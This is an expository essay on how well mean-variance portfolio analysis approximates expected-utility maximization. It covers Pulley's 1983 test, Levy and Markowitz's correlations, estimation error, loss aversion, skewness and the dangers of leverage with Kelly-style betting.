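The formula depends on the investor only through g, which is 1 for log utility. For the asset from the previous section, with an annual mean of 4% and a standard deviation of 20%, it gives a stake of 1 times wealth to any investor with g = 1, whether the period is a year or a month. Over a one-year period with two equally likely outcomes, the exact stakes for three such investors are 1.042 with log utility, 1.014 with exponential utility and 0.962 with quadratic utility. Over one month they are 1.003, 1.001 and 0.997. For an investor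 with power utility and g = 2, the formula gives 0.5, and the exact stakes are 0.516 for a year and 0.501 for a month.

*Comparison of Alternative Utility Functions in Portfolio Selection Problems* (1983) found the same pattern in a larger exercise, where utility functions with different forms but similar absolute risk aversion had similar optimal portfolios. Asset returns in that exercise were normally distributed, so every investor was bound to choose an efficient portfolio, and the similarity concerns only where on the frontier each portfolio lay.

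The coefficient g also explains Hakansson's disasters. Efficiency alone doesn't determine which portfolio on the frontier an investor chooses, but an investor who maximizes E − V/2 chooses one close to the growth-optimal point.

### The 1983 test

In *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility*, Pulley compared the portfolios that maximize expected log utility with those that maximize suitable functions of mean and variance. He reported that the approximations were very good in every case and that the two portfolios were virtually identical in many. He concluded that the mean-variance model could be a "useful surrogate" for at least one popular alternative strategy.

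Accounts of Pulley's data differ. His abstract refers to historical security returns, but Markowitz wrote in a 2012 survey that Pulley assumed particular functional forms for the distribution of returns, generated synthetic histories from them and treated each sample as the true distribution. Both descriptions would be accurate if Pulley had first fitted those forms to historical returns, but neither mentions this step. The difference matters because samples from a smooth distribution may contain fewer crashes than real markets do, and log utility and its mean-variance approximation are most likely to differ in crashes.

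The approximation suits security returns because a security's expected gain over a short period is small relative to its risk. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that, for a bet that either pays off or loses the whole stake, the mean divided by the variance approximates the Kelly fraction when the edge is small, but the Kelly fraction never exceeds all of one's wealth as the edge grows. The ratio and the Kelly fraction nearly agree for the 60% coin, but for an even-money bet that wins 95% of the time the ratio is 4.7 and the Kelly fraction is 0.9.

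A ban on borrowing and short sales also makes the two kinds of portfolio more alike. Frahm (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Estimators for the Log-Optimal Portfolio*, gives the exact condition for a portfolio to be log-optimal under such a ban. The expected ratio of an asset's gross return to the portfolio's gross return must equal 1 for every asset the investor holds and be at most 1 for every other asset. Suppose one stock has a gross return of 1.3 or 0.9 and another, independently, has 1.15 or 0.95, all at even odds, while a safe asset returns 1.02. If the investor holds only the first stock, the expected ratio is 0.987 for the second stock and 0.959 for the safe asset. Both are below 1, so the log investor puts everything in the first stock.

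Someone who maximizes the around-mean formula makes the same choice. This agreement is little evidence that the formula is accurate, because both investors would like to borrow and have reached the same limit. The example also shows that an efficient portfolio need not be the tangency portfolio, which here has 40% in the first stock and 60% in the second. Estrada (2012) compares maximizing the geometric mean and maximizing the Sharpe ratio as rival criteria for choosing a portfolio. Pulley's result supports using mean and variance to find the growth-optimal portfolio, but it doesn't imply that the portfolio with the best Sharpe ratio is an adequate substitute.

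### How to measure closeness

Percentage differences in expected utility are hard to interpret because utility has no natural zero or unit. Suppose one portfolio has an expected log return of 0.0785 and another 0.0750. If initial wealth is 1, the second portfolio has 4.5% less expected utility. If the same wealth is written as 100, every utility rises by 4.6 and the shortfall becomes 0.07%. Certainty equivalents avoid this problem. The second portfolio's certainty equivalent is 0.35% lower, whatever the units.

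Pulley returned to this subject in a two-page comment, *Mean-Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1985). Yoram Kroll, Haim Levy and Markowitz had proposed an index that measures a portfolio's utility gain over a naive portfolio as a share of the best possible gain. Pulley accepted that adding a constant to the utility function or rescaling it does not change the index, but objected that the ratio was arbitrary. He wanted a measure that gives the same values for all utility functions that rank gambles the same way, as the certainty equivalent does.

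Very different portfolios can score almost the same even on a well-chosen utility measure, because expected utility is nearly flat around its maximum. Suppose two stocks each have an expected return of 10% a year and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.3. An equal split between them gives an expected growth rate of about 8.7% a year. A 60/40 split lowers this by only 0.03 percentage points, and putting everything in one stock lowers it by 0.7 points. Virtually identical portfolios are therefore much stronger evidence that one method approximates another than nearly equal utility is.

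### Other tests with log utility

Markowitz had tested the idea long before Pulley. In his 1959 book he observed that a function of mean and variance closely approximates expected log utility if a portfolio's returns are not "too spread out", and illustrated this with a few historical distributions.

Latané proposed a similar approximation in 1959, estimating the geometric mean from the arithmetic mean and the variance. A decade later, *Geometric Mean Approximations of Individual Security and Portfolio Performance*, by Young and Trent, tested Latané's formula and others that use up to four moments. Young and Trent used monthly and annual returns on individual stocks and on portfolios, a much larger sample than Markowitz's. *Geometric Mean Approximations*, by Jean and Helms (1983), reports that Young and Trent concluded Latané's formula was quite accurate, and offers a more accurate series.

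*Mean-Variance Approximations to the Geometric Mean* (Markowitz, 2012) provides the hardest historical test, comparing six formulas. Three of them, including the around-mean formula but not the around-zero formula, did quite well even on the real returns of the German and Japanese stock markets in the twentieth century, which include extreme moves. This is reassuring because mean-variance formulas are weakest when losses are large.

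A disaster that happens once in a century has a weight of only one hundredth in the average, but the size of the loss still matters a great deal. Suppose 99 years in 100 bring either a 40% gain or a 20% loss with equal probability, and the remaining year brings a 90% loss. The expected log return is 3.3% a year, and the around-mean formula gives 4.5%. If the loss in the bad year is 99% instead, the expected log return falls to 1.0%, while the formula still gives 4.3%. The evidence from Germany and Japan therefore supports the formula for disasters as bad as those two countries had, but not for worse ones.

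Levy and Markowitz's 1979 formula, which fits the logarithm at three points instead of one, doesn't solve this problem. *Utility-Based Portfolios*, a textbook section on growth-optimal investing, gives the version for log utility. If the outer two points are one standard deviation from the mean, it reduces to

E[ln(1 + R)] ≈ ½ ln((1 + E)² − V).

This formula is exact for any gamble with two equally likely outcomes, including the gamble on 1.9 or 0.3, on which both simpler formulas failed. For the two disaster examples, however, it gives 4.3% and 4.1%, hardly better than the around-mean formula.

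Most of these studies measured how well a formula reproduces the expected log return of a given distribution. Pulley's comparison was more demanding because he used an optimizer to choose portfolios. An optimizer searches all possible portfolios for the highest score, so it tends to pick ones that the formula overrates. A formula can therefore have a small average error on a list of stocks and still lead to a bad choice. However, *On the Maximization of the Geometric Mean with Lognormal Return Distribution* proves that, at least when portfolio returns are lognormal, the log investor's best portfolio is mean-variance efficient.

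Jondeau and Rockinger list Pulley's 1981 paper among several early studies that compared maximizing expected utility directly with using the mean-variance criterion. They call the early evidence on whether moments beyond the variance help investors allocate their wealth "rather mixed".

### Estimation error is much larger

All of these comparisons assume that the log investor and the mean-variance investor use the same distribution of returns. Real investors have to estimate that distribution, and their estimation errors can be far larger than the error from the mean-variance approximation.

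Frahm measured both kinds of error on simulated data. In one experiment he drew 250 days of returns on 100 stocks, each with an expected return of 10% a year, a standard deviation of 20% and correlations of 0.3. He computed the portfolio with the highest average log return over those days and the portfolio that maximizes the average of R − R²/2, without borrowing or short sales in either case. Over 100 repetitions, the standard algorithm for the log portfolio took 5.6 seconds on average, and the quadratic algorithm took 0.01 seconds. The largest difference in any stock's weight was 0.017. This overstates the approximation error, because the log algorithm stops just short of the optimum, and the quadratic portfolios had slightly higher average log returns than the portfolios it produced. Frahm writes that weights computed from daily returns typically differ only from the fourth digit on.

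Both portfolios had an average log return of about 49% a year in the sample, far more than they could be expected to earn afterward. The stocks are interchangeable, so the true log-optimal portfolio holds them all equally, and its expected log return is about 9.4% a year. Frahm proves that this bias is general. On average, the best portfolio in a sample has a higher log return in that sample than the true optimum is expected to earn, and a lower one afterward.

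A second experiment used only two such stocks, where the best portfolio is half in each. Of 100 portfolios estimated from 250 days of data, 91 put everything in one stock. This happened because, with these variances, the investor puts everything in one stock if its estimated mean is just 2.8 percentage points higher than the other's. After one year of data, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 24 points, so a gap that large is very likely. After ten years, the standard error is still 7.5 points.

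Frahm also simulated how often the estimated portfolio would hold only one stock when there are more stocks to choose from. The best portfolio in these simulations always holds them all in equal amounts.

| Number of stocks | 250 days (one year) | 2,500 days | 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 53% | 22% |
| 50 | 70% | 26% | 6% |
| 100 | 65% | 22% | 5% |

When Frahm gave the optimizer the true expected returns and let it estimate only the second moments, the extreme portfolios in the two-stock experiment disappeared. Errors in the estimated means therefore cause nearly all the damage. For the two stocks, a mistake of one percentage point in the weights reduces growth by about 0.0003 percentage points a year, while holding a single stock reduces it by 0.7.

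*Utility-Based Portfolios* concludes that finer formulas may bring no benefit in practice. Estimation errors are an order of magnitude larger than the possible gain, and some of the finer formulas are not concave in the weights, so an optimizer can settle on a portfolio that is only locally optimal. The textbook cites Pulley's 1983 paper in support. The textbook also shows how to maximize average log utility directly with modern convex optimization, so saving computer time is a weaker reason for using mean and variance than it was in 1983.

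Estimation error also affects how to interpret a comparison like Pulley's. Simaan (2014), in *The opportunity cost of mean–variance choice under estimation risk*, points out that the mean-variance portfolio is suboptimal by definition when researchers evaluate portfolios on the same data they used to choose them. Direct maximization of expected utility fits every detail of the sample, including chance patterns that won't recur. Simaan therefore compared the two methods on new data, with both investors facing estimation risk. Because in-sample tests are biased against mean-variance analysis, a close match in such a test is, if anything, stronger evidence that the approximation is harmless.

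Markowitz's remedy treats uncertainty about the mean as part of the risk. An investor who isn't sure which hypothesis about a stock is true should average the expected returns under each hypothesis, weighted by belief. The variance should be the average variance under the hypotheses plus the variance of the expected return across them. In the two-stock case, suppose the investor believes beforehand that the true difference in means is probably small, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If one stock then beats the other by 7.5 points a year for ten years, the investor should expect a future gap of only 0.5 points. The resulting portfolio is about 59/41 instead of 100/0. A log investor and a mean-variance investor would both make this correction, and it improves their portfolios far more than switching rules would.

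### What a close match implies about log utility

Pulley's evidence supports using mean-variance analysis to approximate log utility, but it gives investors no reason to have log utility. Someone with relative risk aversion of 5 can use the same mean-variance frontier with the same small error, but should choose a much more cautious portfolio on it. If they maximized E − V/2, they would get a portfolio suited to an investor with log utility.

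The match also makes it harder to infer investors' preferences from their holdings. If a fund's portfolio is equally close to the log optimum and to a point on the efficient frontier, an observer can't tell from its holdings whether the manager wants the highest growth rate or is trading off mean against variance with a coefficient near 1.

Pulley's comparison leaves Rubinstein's case for log utility mostly intact, because Rubinstein wanted a solvable model of the whole market, and Pulley takes the market's returns as given. The comparison does weaken one reason an individual investor might have had for abandoning mean-variance analysis after reading Rubinstein. Over a short enough period, an investor who agrees with Rubinstein about log utility can keep using mean-variance analysis, set the coefficient on variance to one half, and hold nearly the portfolio that maximizes expected log utility.

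## How well the approximation serves other utility functions

In *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility*, Pulley found that log investors lose almost nothing by relying on mean and variance. Most people are probably more risk-averse than a log investor. Whether the result applies to them depends largely on whether they can adjust how much risk they take.

The around-mean expansion also works for power utility. Let c again be the standard deviation of final wealth as a fraction of its expected value. For an investor with relative risk aversion g, the utility cost of risk is then proportional to

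g c²/2 − g(g + 1)(skewness × c³)/6 + g(g + 1)(g + 2)(kurtosis × c⁴)/24 + …

The mean-variance formula keeps only the term in c². For the annual return used earlier (c = 0.2, skewness −0.5, kurtosis 4), the next two terms would add 15% to the variance term for a log investor and 76% for an investor with g = 5 who holds the same portfolio.

But an investor with g = 5 would take only about a fifth as much risk as the log investor, so c would be 0.04 and the two terms would add only 6%. An investor with g = ½ would take about twice as much risk as the log investor, and the terms would add 30%. The approximation is therefore worst for cautious investors when everyone holds the same portfolio, but worst for bold ones when people choose their own exposure.

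### Correlations over fixed portfolios

The best-known test used fixed portfolios. In *Approximating expected utility by a function of mean and variance*, Levy and Markowitz (1979) treated the past returns of each fund or stock as the true distribution of its future returns. They calculated each one's expected utility exactly, approximated it from the mean and variance, and correlated the two sets of numbers. They did this for log utility, for (1 + R)^a with a between 0.1 and 0.9, and for exponential utility, −e^(−b(1 + R)), with b between 0.1 and 10.

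In his 2012 survey, Markowitz gives these correlations for log utility:

| Return histories | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 149 investment funds, annual returns | 0.997 |
| 97 single stocks, annual returns | 0.880 |
| 97 single stocks, monthly returns | 0.995 |
| 19 portfolios of five or six stocks, annual returns | 0.998 |

The mean-variance approximation fits poorly for single stocks held for a year, but shortening the holding period or adding a handful of other stocks is enough to restore the fit. The same pattern held for the other utility functions.

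Over the 149 funds, the correlation was 0.999 for the square root and at least 0.997 for every other function except the exponentials with b = 3, 5 and 10, for which it was 0.949, 0.855 and 0.447.

At current wealth, relative risk aversion is b for an exponential investor and 1 − a for an investor with utility (1 + R)^a. Every function with a correlation of 0.997 or more therefore had a relative risk aversion of about 1 or less. The three functions with lower correlations were the only ones tested that had higher relative risk aversion than the logarithm, and two of their values fall between 2 and 5, the range where Toda guesses most people are. Levy and Markowitz did not test power utility with relative risk aversion above 1.

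The correlation falls because a cautious investor's expected utility depends mostly on the worst years, which can be very different for two funds with the same mean and variance. With b = 1, a year with a 30% loss contributes 1.5 times as much disutility as a year with a 10% gain. With b = 5 it contributes 7.4 times as much, and with b = 10 it contributes 55 times as much. For power utility with g = 5, the ratio is 6.1, so the correlation would probably have dropped there too.

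### The blank-check defense

Levy and Markowitz defended the approximation by arguing that b = 10 does not describe real investors. An investor with this function would prefer a sure 10% gain to a gamble with a 50% chance of a blank check, which they could fill in for any sum, and a 50% chance of no gain or loss. The sure gain has a utility of −e^(−11), or about −0.37e^(−10), while the gamble has a utility of at most −0.5e^(−10). They called such an investor "pathologically risk averse". Markowitz, Reid and Tew later turned the example into a measure in *The Value of a Blank Check* (1994) and used a survey to suggest a range of plausible values.

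The example rules out b = 10 but not b = 3 or b = 5, because an exponential investor prefers the sure 10% only if e^(−0.1b) is below one half, which requires b to be above 6.9. A 50% chance of a blank check is worth the same as a sure gain of 23.1% for b = 3 and 13.9% for b = 5. Many people would find 13.9% absurdly low too. But a power investor with g = 5 would accept a sure 18.9% instead of the gamble, so a test strict enough to exclude b = 5 comes close to excluding the cautious end of Toda's range.

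The defense is not inherently circular, because the blank-check question concerns only preferences, and a survey could have shown that many people have the supposedly pathological ones. But the approximation had already failed for b = 10 when the argument appeared, and the argument covers only the worst of the three failures. Markowitz (1991), in *Individual versus Institutional Investing*, wrote that most researchers had found mean-variance choice to do quite well for "reasonable" utility functions. That finding is informative only if researchers decide which functions are reasonable before they see the fit. If a relative risk aversion of 5 is reasonable, the correlation of 0.855 is a counterexample, at least for people who must hold one of the funds.

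A stronger defense is that nobody with b = 10 would put all their money in one of these funds. Take again the asset that returns +24% or −16% in a year. An exponential investor's best stake is 1.014/b of wealth, and the approximation, mean/(b × variance), gives 1/b. With b = 10, the stakes are 10.1% and 10%. The proportional error is the same for every b, although the correlations differ enormously. The correlation of 0.447 shows that mean and variance rank all-or-nothing holdings badly for a very cautious investor. That matters more to someone who can't hold a safe asset, and so can't scale down the risk.

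### From ranking funds to choosing portfolios

A very high correlation does not guarantee a good portfolio. At a correlation of 0.997, the approximation's errors have a standard deviation about 8% as large as that of expected utility across the funds. If the funds' expected log returns have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the typical error is about 0.15 points a year, which may be enough to change the ranking of the best few funds. The correlation also gives equal weight to all 149 funds, including many that no investor would choose. An investor who combines securities freely can build portfolios unlike any of these funds.

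Kroll, Levy and Markowitz dealt with this in *Mean-Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization*, the 1984 paper on which Pulley wrote his comment. They replaced the finite list with all the portfolios that an investor can form under the standard constraints, which are that the weights add up to one and none is negative. For a given utility function, one calculation finds the portfolio with the highest expected utility. Another searches the mean-variance efficient portfolios for the one with the highest expected utility. The utility efficiency index compares the two:

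This ratio measures how well the approximation serves a given utility function: (expected utility of the best efficient portfolio − expected utility of a naive portfolio) / (highest attainable expected utility − expected utility of the naive portfolio).

An index of 1 means that an investor loses nothing by choosing only among efficient portfolios, and an index of 0 means that the best efficient portfolio is no better than the naive one.

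They found that the best efficient portfolio came close to the true optimum. Whelan points out that the search uses the investor's exact utility function, so it shows that a good portfolio exists on the frontier but not that any particular rule will find it. Markowitz considers its existence enough, because an investor can pick it out without anyone knowing their utility function. That assumes people are good at recognizing the portfolio that suits them, which the index does not test.

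Other researchers varied the return distributions. Dexter, Yu and Ziemba in 1980 and Simaan in 1993 each fitted a family of distributions to historical returns and solved for the loss from using mean and variance. Louis Ederington argued that a few decades of history contain too few extreme years for a fair test, so in 1995 he built 10,000 artificial years for each of 130 mutual funds by drawing four quarterly returns at random for each year.

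An investor who trades over many periods needs a derived utility function, which gives the highest expected utility the investor can later attain from each level of wealth today. For a log investor without trading costs, this function is also a logarithm, but with trading costs and changing odds it usually has no simple formula. In 2003, Markowitz and Erik van Dijk replaced it with a function of mean and variance. Their method did nearly as well as the optimal strategy on investment problems small enough for a computer to solve exactly. Kritzman, Myrgren and Page reported in 2009 that State Street Bank had used the method successfully to rebalance clients' portfolios.

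In 2014, Markowitz reviewed half a century of such work and judged it "generally supportive" of mean-variance analysis, with caveats that nobody had initially anticipated. He wrote or co-wrote several of the studies, but much of the supporting evidence came from others.

### Whelan's formula for the whole portfolio

Whelan dispenses with the search along the frontier. He expands the utility function around risk-free wealth, which is what the investor would have after putting everything in the safe asset. This point stays fixed whatever portfolio the investor considers. If F is the safe gross return, x the list of risky weights and g the relative risk aversion at risk-free wealth, the investor approximately maximizes

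xᵀμ − (g/2F) xᵀMx,

where M = Σ + μμᵀ is the matrix of second moments. The best weights satisfy Mx = (F/g)μ. To see where the factor 1/(1 + S²) mentioned earlier comes from, with S the highest available Sharpe ratio, try a multiple of the tangency mix, x = kΣ⁻¹μ. Then Σx = kμ and μμᵀx = kS²μ, so Mx = k(1 + S²)μ. The equation therefore holds when

k = F/[g(1 + S²)].

The derivation assumes only a smooth concave utility function and returns with finite moments. It proves that some multiple of the tangency portfolio solves the quadratic problem, but how closely that problem resembles the investor's actual problem depends on the data.

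Whelan checked this with 1,196 months of inflation-adjusted American returns, from July 1926 to February 2026. One dataset contains stocks and long-term government bonds, and the other ten industry portfolios. For power utility, he compared the formula's portfolio with the one that maximizes average utility over the same months, which he found numerically. His naive portfolio invests the same total amount in risky assets as the formula's portfolio but splits it equally among them. The shortfall in the table is the percentage of the attainable gain over this naive portfolio that the formula misses.

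| Relative risk aversion | Formula: stocks, bonds (multiples of wealth) | Optimum: stocks, bonds | Shortfall, two assets | Shortfall, ten industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 3.19, 4.79 | 2.83, 4.87 | 4.86% | undefined |
| 2 | 1.59, 2.40 | 1.56, 2.46 | 0.58% | 2.46% |
| 3 | 1.06, 1.60 | 1.07, 1.63 | 0.22% | 1.28% |
| 5 | 0.64, 0.96 | 0.66, 0.97 | 1.45% | 0.87% |

The log figure for two assets appears to be wrong. The expected utilities that Whelan prints beside it imply a shortfall of about 9.2%, so his claim that the formula captures at least 95% of the attainable gain fails for log utility. The other figures match his printed utilities.

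The log investor loses about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. The same loss would be a shortfall of only 1.9% if the naive alternative were a safe asset with zero return, which illustrates Pulley's complaint that the index depends on an arbitrary benchmark. At a relative risk aversion of 5, the 1.45% shortfall amounts to a loss of about 0.002 percentage points a year.

The log investor's portfolio in this exercise is eight times their wealth, which makes it a severe test of the approximation. The optimal portfolio holds less stock than the formula recommends. Whelan attributes the difference to the positive skewness of stock returns, but positive skewness would be a reason to hold more stock. More likely, the difference arises because a very bad month for stocks brings an investor with this much leverage close to ruin, which reduces log utility far more than it reduces a quadratic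 function.

With the ten industries, a log investor following the formula would invest more than four times their wealth, and in at least one month would have lost more than all of that wealth. The logarithm of negative wealth is undefined, so the shortfall cannot be calculated. Whelan therefore has to leave this case out of the table of results, even though it is the formula's worst failure.

The ranking in Whelan's exercise is the opposite of the one in the 1979 correlations, where the log investor was easy to approximate and the cautious investors were not. Each of Whelan's investors chooses an exposure, so the cautious ones hold small positions, for which a quadratic approximation is accurate.

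This comparison is stricter than a search along the frontier, because the formula yields a single portfolio and any error in its scale adds to the shortfall. But he takes the means and covariances, which nobody knew in 1926, from the same century of returns on which he evaluates the portfolios, so the shortfalls measure only the loss from the approximation. Frahm's experiments suggest that an investor who had to estimate the means would lose much more.

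The approximation is more accurate for the tangency mix than for the total amount invested. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, added only the skewness term to the quadratic problem. This raised the log investor's total risky position by about 14% with two assets and 5% with ten industries, whereas the fuller correction described earlier lowered it. The proportions of the assets again barely changed. Small errors in scale do little harm. In the quadratic problem, someone who holds 10% too much of the right mix loses only 1% of the gain from investing.

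An investor can also hold a mean-variance efficient portfolio at every moment and still end with wealth that is not mean-variance efficient. *Mean-Variance versus Expected Utility in Dynamic Investment Analysis* (2002) proves that, among the utility functions with linear risk tolerance, only the quadratic makes final wealth mean-variance efficient when investors can trade continuously. An investor with quadratic utility puts less at risk after gains, giving up very high outcomes to reduce variance. Investors with log or power utility keep the same fraction of their wealth at risk, and accept more variance than necessary for the same mean because they value those high outcomes.

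### Kinked utility and loss aversion

All of these functions are smooth, so a parabola fits them well over a small enough range. A kinked function has a corner where its slope changes abruptly, and no parabola fits a corner, however small the range. The best-known kinked functions describe loss aversion, a central idea in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. Loss-averse people measure outcomes from a reference point, often their current wealth, and losses matter more to them than equal gains.

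An investor who counts a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain, and is otherwise neutral toward risk, buys none of the asset that returns +24% or −16% in a year, because the gain contributes 0.12 and the loss contributes −0.16. An investor who maximizes a function of mean and variance always buys at least a little of such an asset, because its expected return is above the safe rate and variance shrinks faster than the mean as the stake gets smaller.

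Shorter holding periods increase the disagreement. For the same asset, the possible gain is only 1.12 times the possible loss over one month, and 1.03 times over one day. The loss-averse investor needs a ratio of at least 2, which in this example requires a holding period of about 2.8 years. Samuelson's theorem about small risks does not apply here because it assumes utility is smooth.

This investor's preferences depend on only two numbers, the mean return and the expected loss, because the expected gain minus twice the expected loss equals the mean return minus the expected loss. Expected loss is therefore an exact measure of risk for this investor, while variance is not. Markowitz challenged people who advocate other measures of risk, such as the average loss in the worst outcomes, either to reject expected utility or to show that their measure approximates it better than variance does.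 They can show a better approximation for kinked utility functions, but they would still have to argue that investors have, or should have, such preferences.

The function above is concave, so if returns are elliptical, a loss-averse investor dislikes variance for a given mean and picks a portfolio on the efficient frontier, although the usual formula gives the wrong amount to invest. Prospect theory's full value function is S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses. A person with such a function may welcome extra variance when a loss is likely, and may then choose an inefficient portfolio.

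Full-scale optimization avoids approximation altogether. Researchers choose a utility function, calculate it for every past return of every candidate portfolio, and use a computer to find the portfolio with the highest average utility. The method uses the whole return distribution and also works for kinked utility functions. Frahm's calculation of log-optimal portfolios is an example.

In *Optimal Hedge Fund Allocations* (2005), Cremers, Kritzman and Page compared mean-variance with full-scale optimization on hedge funds, whose returns are often skewed and fat-tailed. Mean-variance optimization served investors with power utility nearly as well as full-scale optimization did, but it served investors with kinked or S-shaped utility badly. In these tests, the shape of the utility function therefore mattered more than the shape of the returns. In 2007 Adler and Kritzman reported that the advantage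 of full-scale optimization persisted on data they had not used to choose the portfolios.

### Skewness and stochastic dominance

A mean-variance rule can give the wrong choice when returns are positively skewed, even if utility is smooth. One gamble gives a 25% gain and another a 50% gain, each with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The 50% gamble is never worse and sometimes better, so everyone who prefers more money to less should choose it.

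The 25% gamble has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while the 50% gamble has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who maximizes the mean minus 5/2 times the variance scores them at 2.5% and 0. This investor chooses the 25% gamble because the larger gain raises the variance penalty by more than it raises the mean. A power investor with a relative risk aversion of 5 would prefer the 50% gamble, valuing it at a sure 4.5% and the 25% gamble at a sure 3.2%.

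*Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) discusses this kind of conflict as the Borch paradox, after the economist Karl Borch. Whenever a mean-variance investor is indifferent between two portfolios with different means and variances, it is possible to construct two gambles with the same means and variances, one of which never does worse than the other. Mean-variance preferences therefore cannot be a sound theory of choice among all conceivable gambles. The paradox is a weaker objection to Markowitz's practical claim. No market would offer the 50% gamble for long alongside a safe asset that returns nothing, because everyone would borrow to buy the gamble. How much the paradox matters in practice depends on how closely real securities resemble that gamble.

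Stochastic dominance lets researchers test how well the approximation serves other investors without choosing a utility function. One portfolio dominates another at second order if every risk-averse investor likes it at least as much. To test a single portfolio, researchers check whether anyone in a given class of investors would choose it. A portfolio with gross return y is best for an investor with utility u only if shifting a little money from it into any available asset would not raise expected utility. That is, E[u'(y)(x − y)] ≤ 0 for every asset, where x is the asset's gross return. If no utility function in the class meets this condition, no investor in the class should hold the portfolio.

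Post (2014) applied such a test to the tangency portfolio in *Standard Stochastic Dominance*. He considered investors whose absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence, −u'''/u'', never rise with wealth. Log and power utility belong to this class, exponential utility is on its boundary, and quadratic utility is outside it. All investors in the class like positive skewness.

His assets were Treasury bills and 25 portfolios of American stocks, sorted by company size and by past return over the previous month, the eleven months before that, or the four years before the past year. He used each of these three sorts with holding periods of a month, a quarter and a year, which made nine samples ending in 2013. In each sample he mixed the tangency portfolio with Treasury bills until the mix had the same standard deviation as the stock market. No investor in the class would have chosen this mix in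 any of the nine samples.

Small companies whose shares have recently fallen explain most of this. In one sample their returns had a skewness of 5.35, compared with 0.21 for small companies whose shares had risen. Post suggests that many of them carry a lot of debt and behave like call options, with limited losses and occasional enormous gains. When he sorted stocks by their returns over the eleven months, the tangency portfolio held short positions in these companies, which made it negatively skewed. The suboptimality was worse over longer holding periods.

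The broader second-order test, which allows any risk-averse utility function, had difficulty rejecting the tangency portfolio. Post argues that this is only because the test allows implausible preferences. When he applied it to the market portfolio, the utility function that came closest to justifying that portfolio had constant marginal utility over most returns, then dropped abruptly to zero marginal utility at large gains, so an investor with that function would not care whether a very good year was even better.

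In the most extreme sample, the first dollar that an investor moved from the tangency portfolio into small losing stocks would have added the equivalent of 21.5% a year. This overstates the gain from moving all their money, because each further dollar adds less. The tangency portfolio was also unusually extreme, because Post estimated it from 25 stock portfolios with no limits on short sales and, for annual returns, fewer than 90 observations. It therefore fits many patterns that arose by chance, and Post treats the sample as the true distribution.

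These results do not contradict the small shortfalls that Whelan found for cautious investors in broad industries over monthly periods. A portfolio can fail an exact test of optimality and still give almost the highest attainable utility, because expected utility is nearly flat around its maximum. But this flatness can't explain an error as large as 21.5%, even if part of it is chance. Skewness of this kind matters little to log or power investors who hold broad funds. If a mean-variance optimizer leads them to short small stocks that have fallen sharply, however, they risk rare, large losses, and the variance formula understates how much this reduces their utility.

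## How leverage, options and long holding periods break the approximation

As wealth approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. Mean and variance describe the average return and how widely returns are spread, but not how close the worst return comes to wiping the investor out. This omission hardly matters for the diversified portfolios without borrowing in most tests so far, because no outcome brings wealth near zero. It matters when investors borrow, buy options, put much of their wealth into one risk or wait a long time between trades.

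### Two bets

The quadratic rule maximizes the around-zero formula. For a single bet, it therefore stakes the mean return divided by the average squared return.

Suppose a bet pays 9 to 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses the stake. Its mean return is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 = 1 and its average squared return is 0.2 × 81 + 0.8 = 17, so the rule gives a stake of 1/17, or 5.9%, of wealth. The log investor stakes 11.1%, nearly twice as much. The rule's stake is too small because the formula counts the chance of a large gain as risk, and this lowers expected log growth from 4.4% to 3.6% per bet.

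Another bet gains 20% with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses the stake. The mean return is 0.08 and the average squared return is 0.136, so the rule gives a stake of 0.588 of wealth, while the log investor stakes 0.40. After a loss, an investor who follows the rule has 41% of their wealth left, compared with 60% for the log investor. Expected log growth per bet is about 1.14% at the rule's stake and 1.82% at the log investor's, and it would fall to zero at a stake of about 0.685.

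For any bet that gains b or loses a per unit staked, the log investor's stake is E/(ab), where E is the mean return. The average squared return equals ab + (b − a)E, so the quadratic rule gives a stake of E/(ab + (b − a)E). The two stakes are equal when the gain and loss are equal, as with the 60% coin. The quadratic stake is too small when the gain is larger than the loss and too large when the loss is larger.

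Using the variance instead doesn't help. Reflecting the second bet around its mean gives a bet that loses 4% with probability 0.9 and gains 116% with probability 0.1. The mean is still 8% and the standard deviation is still 36%, so every mean-variance rule stakes the same on both versions. A log investor who can borrow without interest would stake 1.72 times their wealth on the reflected bet, compared with 0.40 on the original.

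Staking too much is the more dangerous mistake, because it can make a favorable bet lose money over time. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) gives an example in which the investor gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% with probability 0.05, and cannot stake more than their wealth. The approximation leads the investor to stake everything, which gives an expected log growth of −1.7% per bet, the lowest of any permitted stake. The best stake is two-thirds of wealth, with growth of 4.0%.

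### Borrowing

Few securities lose 95% of their value at once, but borrowing can turn a smaller loss into a total one. Suppose the safe rate is zero and an asset gains 14.7% in nine years out of ten and loses 52% in the other. Its mean return is 8% and its standard deviation is 20%. An investor who sets their holding by dividing the mean by the variance puts twice their wealth in the asset and loses 104% of their wealth in the bad year. An investor who follows the quadratic rule holds 1.72 times their wealth, keeps 10% of it after the bad year, and has a long-run growth rate of −2.4% a year. The log investor holds 1.05 times their wealth and has a long-run growth rate of 5.0% a year.

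A log investor will not borrow enough to create any chance of total loss. *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) considers a looser rule for fat-tailed returns, which limits borrowing so that the probability of losing more than the investor's wealth stays at or below a chosen level. The permitted leverage shrinks as the holding period lengthens, at a rate that depends on a tail index α. Quadrupling the holding period halves the permitted leverage when α is 2, as for normal returns, and cuts it to 40% of its original level when α is 1.5, which means fatter tails.

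*Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios* (2007) points out that a log investor who trades at fixed intervals can neither borrow nor sell short if returns are lognormal. The price can fall arbitrarily close to zero, which would ruin a borrower, or rise without limit, which would ruin a short seller. But in continuous time, the Kelly criterion and mean-variance optimization prescribe the same leverage, according to *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (Brockwell, 2023). A log investor facing an expected excess return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20% should therefore hold twice their wealth in the asset if they trade continuously, but no more than their wealth if they trade once a day.

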